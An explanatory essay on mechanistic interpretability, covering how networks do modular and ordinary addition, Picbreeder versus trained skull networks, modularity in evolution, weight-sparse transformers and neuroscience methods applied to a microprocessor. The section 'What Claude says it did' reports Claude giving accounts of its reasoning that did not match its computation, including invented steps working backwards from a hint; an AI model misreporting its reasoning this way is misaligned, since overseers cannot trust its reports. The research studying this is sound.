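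When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, though some networks near it may have used a mixture of the two. Many networks seemed to use neither procedure. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and for deeper networks the figure was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. Their test for circles was strict, though, so it may have excluded networks whose arrangements were nearly circular.

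### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single algorithm, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder narrows the possibilities to a small set and only 10 is in both sets.

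The networks use each frequency in place of a remainder. On a 66-hour clock, a neuron whose activity repeats every six hours responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. On a clock with a prime number of hours, no such repetition fits exactly, so a neuron responds to a looser set of numbers that are roughly equivalent for its frequency. The right answer is the number that scores well at every frequency. A neuron can respond to sums in a given set by responding to the sets that contain the two inputs, which helps explain how the neurons manage without multiplying.

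The proposed algorithm is deliberately abstract, and whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail we include in it. The two ways of multiplying 6 by 8 could also count as one method, since both add up multiples of 8. The theory still predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks built without attention. They also found that on a 66-hour clock, networks tended to use frequencies that divide the numbers into exact sets.

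Several of the same researchers later compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the midpoints of the pizza method in the first layer of neurons, even in the network thought to use the clock method. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

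*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) need not contradict them, even though its networks score as clocks on a measure that Zhong and colleagues devised. Zhong and colleagues' clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17, while the newer networks, which add on a 31-hour clock, score between 0.976 and 0.990. The measure tests only how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found hardly any such dependence in networks that, like the newer ones, receive the two numbers through separate connections. Those networks begin by storing the two positions side by side, so they could score as clocks without adding the angles in their first layer.

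In the same 2026 paper, the clock formulas account for 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza network, and the pizza formulas account for 81% in an artificial clock network. Formulas for the wrong mechanism can therefore still explain much of the variation.

The general idea of adding on circles has held up well in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in image generators that take pictures of two numbers and produce a picture of their sum.

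Modular multiplication had looked like an exception, because networks that learned it seemed to use every frequency at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had missed a neat mechanism because they looked for waves across the numbers in their usual order. On a 7-hour clock, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² (because 9 wraps round to 2), 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This is right because 12 wraps round to 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network turns out to use a few frequencies and to add on a circle as before.

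### 36 + 59 in Claude

A language model has to add ordinary numbers, which don't wrap round, with the same neurons it uses for everything else. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They had trained a second model, easier to interpret, to imitate it using 30 million features in place of neurons. They could then graph which features affected which others for a given question, and test the graph by changing the same features in Claude itself.

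The graph showed two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

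The last-digit feature works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that many people memorise. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing features for the approximate size of the inputs disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore separable and do different jobs, which is part of what makes a mechanism neat.

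The parts are also reusable. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when Claude read a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period of about 39 minutes started at 6 minutes past the hour. It was active again when Claude read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude could work out the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, which would not have happened if Claude were using a store of memorised sums.

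### What Claude says it did

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, which don't match that description.

The likely reason is that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method for adding without writing out the steps. Nothing in this kind of training makes the explanation match the method. The explanation still describes a correct way to add, and Claude might have used it if it had written out the steps before answering.

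In other cases the written steps did match the model's computation. When Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that it had described. But when it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. If someone gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to that answer. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore suggest what to look for, but researchers have to examine the model to find out whether the account is true.

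### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied four other models using the models' own neurons instead of features. They gave each model short questions such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of its activity with activity from other questions. This identified a small set of connected parts, called a circuit. When they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

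Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers (roughly 1.5% of each layer) were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the question. One neuron in the model Llama 3 8B responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to patterns such as both numbers being odd. Each neuron makes certain answers only slightly more likely, but for 226 − 68 their combined effect leads the model to answer 158.

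A program sorted the neurons by the type of simple rule they implement, and it could classify 91% of the 3,200 neurons most important for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. These rules were also the models' main method early in training, so they did not replace an earlier mechanism.

The 96% shows that the researchers had found the right parts, but not that they understood them. The 91% is a better measure of understanding, but the researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the questions that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted, so some of these neurons may do something more complicated. The researchers also used only questions that the models had answered correctly.

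### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The height rises steadily with the number, while the position around the staircase repeats. The representation has several of these repeating parts, which cycle every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. When the researchers kept only the parts of the models' activity that fit this shape, the models kept much of their ability to add.

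On the circle with a period of 10, 36 has the same position as 6, and 59 the same position as 9. Adding their angles gives the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with a period of 100, adding the angles gives the position of 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so this circle gives the answer's approximate size more reliably than its exact value. The two circles therefore do roughly what the two paths in Claude do.

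Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so their accounts differ for reasons beyond the choice of model. Much of the difference comes from the level at which they describe the models. The helix describes how a model represents numbers, while the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that adds up a few waves and is active only when the total is high enough might respond to answers that end in 5, or to those between 150 and 180. Someone who looked at one neuron at a time would see a collection of separate rules.

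The same would be true of the small network that adds on a 113-hour clock. Each of its neurons, taken alone, responds to a strange-looking set of sums. We call the mechanism neat because one short formula with five frequencies describes 433 neurons and predicts what happens when we change them. So to judge whether a model with many heuristics has a messy mechanism, we need to know whether a short description generates those heuristics.

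So far, a neat algorithm explains only part of how language models add. Some important features in Claude don't fit the helix, such as one for answers that begin with 9. No wave with a fixed period could pick out only 9, the nineties and the nine hundreds. Nikankin and colleagues had similarly argued that the waves found in an earlier study of language models were one part of a more complex mechanism. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Addition in language models has an orderly core, made up of a last-digit calculation and an estimate of size, surrounded by rules that nobody has reduced to anything simpler.

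### What the explanations leave out

Even for this simple task, the explanations of language models cover much less than those of the small networks. The account of Claude's addition describes a simplified graph of a model that only imitates Claude. That model's features fail to account for about a fifth of the activity they are meant to reproduce, and the researchers filled the gaps with correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copied Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. The graphs don't show how Claude recognises that a table of measurements or a journal reference calls for addition.

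Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The work is also slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for even a prompt of only tens of words, but current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

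Mechanistic interpretability tries to turn the inner workings of neural networks into algorithms people can understand, and its stated aim is complete reverse-engineering. But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observed in November 2025 that most research in the field deals with only fragments of that aim. Modular addition, the field's standard example, hasn't been completely reverse-engineered either. McCracken and colleagues can't yet say how many neurons a network needs for each frequency, or why networks with a single layer of neurons use every possible frequency when given the numbers as bare symbols but only a handful when they can first learn their own representation of the numbers.

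Some leading researchers have changed their priorities as a result. Neel Nanda, who worked out the clock network, now leads a team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 the team announced it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, the method of listing a model's features, after simple probes did better at detecting harmful requests. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems on which it could measure its progress. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal is also ambitious, but it might not require a complete account of how models work.

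These decisions reflect where effort is likely to be useful, and they don't show that large models have no compact description. Multiplication on a clock, for example, looked tangled until someone put the numbers in a different order. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the DeepMind team in December 2025 that full understanding was still worth pursuing. One way to pursue it is to train networks differently, so that they are more orderly from the start.

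## Two networks that draw the same skull

Training a network to be more orderly is worthwhile only if order can vary while performance stays the same. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, where two networks draw the same picture of a skull. People bred one on the website Picbreeder by choosing pictures they found interesting. The other learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. Ned Block's table of conversations would also behave correctly despite a strange internal structure, but nobody could build it, whereas anyone can inspect these two networks.

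### From coordinates to a picture

Each network computes the colour of one point at a time, rather than storing the skull as a grid of colours. Its inputs are the point's horizontal position x and vertical position y, both ranging from −1 to 1, the point's distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are three numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, at any resolution.

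Each unit inside the network also has a picture, which shows how active the unit is at every point. One type of unit in Picbreeder networks outputs 2e^(−x²) − 1 when its input is x. This is 1 at the centre, 0.56 when x is 0.5 or −0.5, and −0.26 when x is 1 or −1, so the unit's picture is a vertical band that fades equally on both sides. Later units that receive only this value and y draw symmetrical pictures, so a single computation produces both eyes. But a network could also draw the left eye with some units and the right eye with others, and the result could look the same.

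Picbreeder showed its users 15 pictures at a time. A user picked one or more as parents, and the site made the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' networks and sometimes combining them. The networks started small and grew as some changes added units and connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding.

Kumar and colleagues gave the evolved skull network random weights and tried to retrain it, but gradient descent got stuck on its irregular wiring. They then rewrote the network in standard layers, without changing what it computed, and trained a network with that layout from random weights. After 100,000 steps it reproduced the skull. Some setting of its weights would have matched the evolved network's orderly solution, but gradient descent found a different one.

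### Changing one weight at a time

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts to the end. The network contains only 24 different patterns, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains many more patterns. Most are jagged and look nothing like a skull, and the two sides match only in the final picture.

The difference shows when someone changes a single weight. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In a Picbreeder network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every weight Kumar and colleagues changed distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They chose their published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the complete set.

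They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it uses separate computations where one would do, as with the two sides of the skull. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. In the trained apple network, for example, weights that change the size of the apple also change its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which computes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

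### Is the trained network really disorganised?

A network can look messy just because researchers examine it along the wrong axes, as happened with the small network whose two inputs became visible only after a rotation. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained network's activity along the directions in which it varied most. The patterns became slightly tidier but still looked nothing like the evolved network's. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't favour any choice of axes. Only the evolved network's skull still changed in recognisable ways.

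A conventional network, in which every unit outputs its total or zero, also learned jagged and asymmetrical patterns, so these patterns don't seem to come from the odd mixture of units that Picbreeder networks use. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the trained network has a hidden order that a rotation would reveal.

A more serious limitation is that the network was trained on only one skull. That picture doesn't show that mouths can open, and the training didn't reward drawing both sides with one computation. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on several skulls, or trillions, to see whether it would unify the two sides, but they haven't done so.

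Breeding, by contrast, favored networks that change coherently. A picture that random changes usually wrecked would have had few offspring that anyone wanted to keep. It also helped that symmetry appeared early, between the 20th and 36th steps in the skull's ancestry, long before the picture looked like a skull, and later versions inherited it. When Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm in 2011 to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks were larger than the originals. This suggests that the free choice of pictures matters as well as the algorithm.

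*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models selected the pictures. Changing the weights of one skull network from this experiment usually produced smooth variations that still looked like skulls. But the network had no separate controls for the eyes or mouth, so its organization was somewhere between those of the two original skull networks.

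Gradient descent can also produce a partly orderly network. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed units whose pictures nearly duplicated those of other units, and retrained the network after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. To measure order, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero with the same number of weights left. The new method scored above zero, and the number of layers at which it scored highest differed from picture to picture.

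The measure is crude because a weight that does nothing would pass. But the comparison suggests that which connections remain matters more than how many do.

### From one picture to large models

Kumar and colleagues demonstrated fracture and entanglement in small networks that each draw one picture. They conjecture that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn. Much of their evidence comes from models that succeed at one task but fail at a similar one. In three trials of each sum, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025 ChatGPT's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

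These failures suggest that similar tasks run on separate procedures, but they don't prove it. GPT-3 might have used a single procedure for adding and made its mistake earlier, when it read the numbers. The same addition feature in Claude was also active for both an astronomical table and a journal reference, which is evidence that large models reuse procedures.

GPT-4 added up the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues say this might be because it had unified its procedures, or because it had learned more separate cases. The skulls show that a network can behave perfectly and still be disordered inside. But if neither success nor failure on such questions shows whether a model is disordered, the conjecture has to be tested by looking inside large models.

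*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defends a more moderate "fractured understanding hypothesis". It holds that networks gain some real understanding, but typically through a patchwork of rules that each work locally. Because the hypothesis allows that some networks may do better, it fits the evidence from arithmetic more closely than a general judgment about gradient descent would.

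### Two watchmakers

The trained network is as good as the evolved one at drawing this particular skull, but worse when someone wants a skull with its mouth open. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a related reason for expecting order in complex things, based on how they come to exist.

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers often phone them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora assembles ten parts into a stable unit, ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on.

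Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Simon compared the two as follows:

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies to complete | 1 | 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 |
| Chance of completing each attempt | 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million | 0.99¹⁰, or about 9 in 10 |
| Average work lost in an interruption | about 100 parts | about 5 parts |

Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly and loses 20 times as much work per interruption, but has only one assembly to complete instead of 111. Simon multiplied 20,000 by 20, divided by 111, and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. This is roughly double the true figure, because most of Hora's attempts succeed and use ten parts, not five. Tempus has to try to add a part about 2.3 million times per watch and Hora about 1,200 times,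 a ratio of nearly 2,000.

Simon said nobody should take the exact number seriously, and the lesson for biology doesn't depend on it. Complex organisms can evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms along the way, so we should expect many of the complex things we find to consist of nearly separable parts, which affect one another only weakly. But the argument doesn't show that a finished system needs such parts, since Tempus's watches were as fine as Hora's.

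The argument also has less force for gradient descent, because a half-trained network doesn't fall to pieces. The course notes *Chapter 8* summarise another of Simon's examples that helps explain why this matters. A safe with ten dials and 100 positions on each has 10²⁰ combinations, so a burglar would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If each dial clicked at the right position, about 500 would be enough. Gradient descent gets something like a click for every weight at once, since it calculates which way to adjust each one. It can therefore make steady progress without building any stable parts first.

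### When the goal keeps changing

Simulated evolution also tends to produce tangled networks when the goal stays fixed. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Even a network that starts out with separate modules soon loses them, because there is nearly always some connection between modules that would improve its score.

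In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modules could evolve if the goal kept switching between tasks that shared sub-goals. In one simulation, a circuit received two pairs of inputs. Its goal alternated between reporting whether the inputs differed within both pairs and reporting whether they differed within at least one. Both goals require comparing the inputs within each pair, but the results have to be combined differently. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks in such simulations evolved a module for each shared sub-goal. When the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules and left the modules in place.

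Some evidence from nature supports this explanation. Bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones. But changing goals aren't always enough. In the simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the targets alternated, yet no combination of settings led to greater modularity. Changing goals aren't always necessary either. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that modules can evolve when one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body, because separate modules allow a new pattern to evolve without disrupting the old ones.

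*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* notes that in other explanations, modularity is a side effect with no direct advantage. One possible source is pressure to limit connections, which take up space and energy in a brain. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina. The networks became much more modular when evolution favoured fewer connections as well as right answers, even though the goal didn't change.

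Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that penalising connections also leads networks to organise their modules into hierarchies. Without the penalty, hierarchies didn't evolve even for hierarchical tasks. Networks that evolved with it performed better and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy helped them adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity, so order can be useful for a reason other than the one that produced it.

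### Training with most weights at zero

OpenAI's best-known attempt to train language models to have a more orderly internal structure also limits connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit then had just a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

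Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the model at its average activity. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

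The complete circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the model writes a double or single closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket where it needed two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This success is strong evidence that the researchers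 understood the circuit. The mistake also shows that a neat mechanism can be a poor one, since a program that counted the brackets would not make it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that current chips are built to multiply large blocks of numbers, and they run little faster when some of those numbers are scattered zeros. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

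Even in the small models, concepts in harder tasks still spread over several units that also do other jobs. The researchers examined only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. The method worked less well on the other task they tried.

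A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is a stricter test than finding a small circuit, because a weight with a clear function in one circuit may do something different in another.

A network can be trained for order without removing connections. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the researchers behind the skull comparison, helped develop one such method, described in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). A second network learns to compress the first network's activity patterns into a few numbers and then reconstruct the patterns from those numbers. The first network receives a penalty when the reconstruction is poor, so it learns to do its task with more regular patterns.

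On a Picbreeder butterfly, gradient descent produced more symmetrical units with this penalty than without it, although the results varied with the random starting weights. The networks trained with the penalty also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. These results weaken the suspicion that gradient descent can't find orderly solutions, but finding them may reduce accuracy somewhat.

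The penalty had a clearer benefit when a transformer learned to divide on a 97-hour clock. With weight decay alone, the median network needed 98,000 training steps to get at least 99% of new problems right. Adding the most effective version of the penalty, which applied to the network's attention, reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the penalty reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight networks with the penalty never reached 99% in the time allowed.

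Running and training a second network adds computation to each step, so the savings in computation are smaller than the savings in steps. Both kinds of network could eventually solve nearly all the problems, but they usually did so much sooner with the penalty. Sheppard and colleagues tested the penalty only on small networks, and one version of it succeeded in seven of eight runs with weight decay but only one of eight without.

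## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

When a network looks disorderly, researchers often can't tell whether it really is or whether their methods are poor. One way to find out is to try the methods on something that is certainly orderly. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using standard neuroscience methods to analyse a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

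### How the chip works

The 6502 repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off, and carries it out. It keeps the numbers it is working on in one-byte registers. If the instruction is to add, the signals connect the right registers to the arithmetic logic unit, and a later instruction may save the result in memory. A clock synchronizes the chip's parts. The arithmetic logic unit contains a one-byte adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

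This is a neat mechanism. One of the chip's designers, Bill Mensch, drew the entire layout on a single sheet of paper about 3.5 by 4 feet, according to Archaeology magazine's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*. The same description covers every game the chip can run, because the games differ only in the instructions and data the chip reads from memory. Jonas and Kording counted an analysis as successful if it led towards this description.

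The simulation came from the Visual6502 project, whose members dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections among 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran the simulated chip for ten seconds on each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was slow and had no working controls, so nobody played the games and the chip only started each one up. But the researchers could record every transistor at every moment, which is far more than anyone can do with a human brain.

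### Wiring and damage

The chip already had a complete wiring diagram, which many neuroscientists hope to have for the brain. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had used an algorithm to group the transistors around three registers into types by their positions and connections. One type stored digital states, two mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires.

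The chip has only one physical kind of transistor, though a naive reader might mistake these groups for different kinds of component, like the different kinds of cell in a brain. The groups did correspond to real functions, which makes this one of the more successful analyses. However, the researchers identified those functions using the chip's original schematics, and neuroscientists have no such schematics for the brain.

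Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether it still drew the first picture of each game. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. Damaging any of the rest made no difference. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked could mistakenly conclude that a transistor was dedicated to *Donkey Kong* because damaging it stopped only that game.

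These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits. A fault in an adder stops a game only if the game needs the affected sum before it shows its first picture, so the result depends on the game's program as much as on the transistor. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had imagined a similar mistake. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, picks out the few with display problems and finds that they share damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but this doesn't explain how the computer works.

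### Recording the chip's activity

Neuroscientists often try to work out what a neuron does by plotting how its activity varies with something in the outside world, such as the angle of a line. To do the same for the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a transistor "firing". They compared each transistor's firing rate while the chip ran *Space Invaders* with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen.

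A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of them fired most at one particular level. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they presented had no direct connection with brightness, but a naive reader would conclude from the tuning that these transistors help to set it. The tuning probably arose because the chip was doing different work at different stages of the game, and the picture happened to differ between those stages too. People who label a language model's features by what activates them could make the same mistake.

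The next analysis measured correlations among 64 transistors in the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, yet how often many transistors fired together differed greatly from what would be expected if they acted independently. Real neurons show the same combination of weak correlations in pairs and strong coordination in groups, and researchers often hope this pattern will reveal how the neurons interact. The chip's very simple interactions also produce it, so the pattern reveals less about interactions than they hope.

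When averaged over regions of the chip, the activity looked much like brain waves, with rhythms that varied from region to region. On the chip, the particular rhythms are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested for Granger causality, or whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. The test correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

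Finally, they analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once, using a standard method to approximate each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of six patterns over time. They chose six because it gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

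These signals belong to the true description of the chip, so the method had found something real. But a researcher without the list of 25 signals would have had to guess what the patterns were, and the clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is computing.

The methods missed the cycle of instructions largely because they averaged over it. The same adder can work on a score at one moment and a position on the screen at the next, and an average over thousands of steps mixes these uses. Weighted sums are also poor at describing a gate whose output depends on a combination of inputs. None of the methods tested for a hierarchy, in which gates make up adders and adders make up an arithmetic unit.

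### What a failed search shows

How much we learn from a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be neat or messy, and our methods would recognise a neat mechanism only one time in ten. If they find nothing, the probability that the system is neat falls only from 50% to about 47%. If the methods would recognise a neat mechanism nine times in ten, the probability falls to about 9%.

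One chip isn't enough to estimate how often these methods succeed, but it shows that they can fail even on a neat mechanism with complete data. So if they don't find a neat algorithm in a brain, that is weak evidence that the brain lacks one. It isn't evidence for a neat algorithm either, since the methods would presumably fail on a messy system too. Positive results from brains call for equal caution, because the same methods found in the chip tuning, rhythms and parts that seemed specific to one behaviour.

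### Is a chip a fair test?

One could object that methods designed for brains might not work on chips, but Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect their methods to do better on a brain. They agree that the two are very different. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. Evolution produced the brain, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand.

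The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, so nearly all its parts serve many purposes, and trying to match parts to particular games was bound to mislead. A nerve circuit that evolved to do one job may not have this problem. Jonas and Kording themselves mention that damage to certain single neurons in worms and flies markedly changes behaviour.

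It is also unclear what would count as success. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how an engineer could test a chip one module at a time and then use the wiring diagram to combine the results. But nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy like the chip's can summarise the brain.

The games were also poor experiments, because even starting one involves many different computations. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from damaging transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The course notes *Neuro4ML* suggest recording and manipulating the transistors only while a player tries to move left, to trace how the signal from the controller becomes a movement on the screen. That would require a simulation with working controls. It is a good suggestion for a chip, but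 as Jonas and Kording say, it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one of a brain's abilities. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches.

### Damaging several parts at once

One improvement is to damage several parts at once. If either of two parts can do a job alone, removing just one makes no difference, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, demonstrated a similar problem in a small network they had evolved to play *Space Invaders*. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for humans.

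When they silenced one neuron at a time, neuron 0 seemed unimportant. But cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. This is odd because silencing the neuron also removes that connection. Without the connection, the neuron probably keeps sending signals to the rest of the network, but the wrong ones.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose parts A and B each earn 100 points alone and still earn only 100 together. If we remove A first, we lose nothing, and then removing B loses 100. In the opposite order, the losses are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives each part a value of 50. Using 1,000 random removal orders for the network, they found that neuron 0 was the most important. In some pairs of parts, damaging the second restored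 performance that damaging the first had disrupted.

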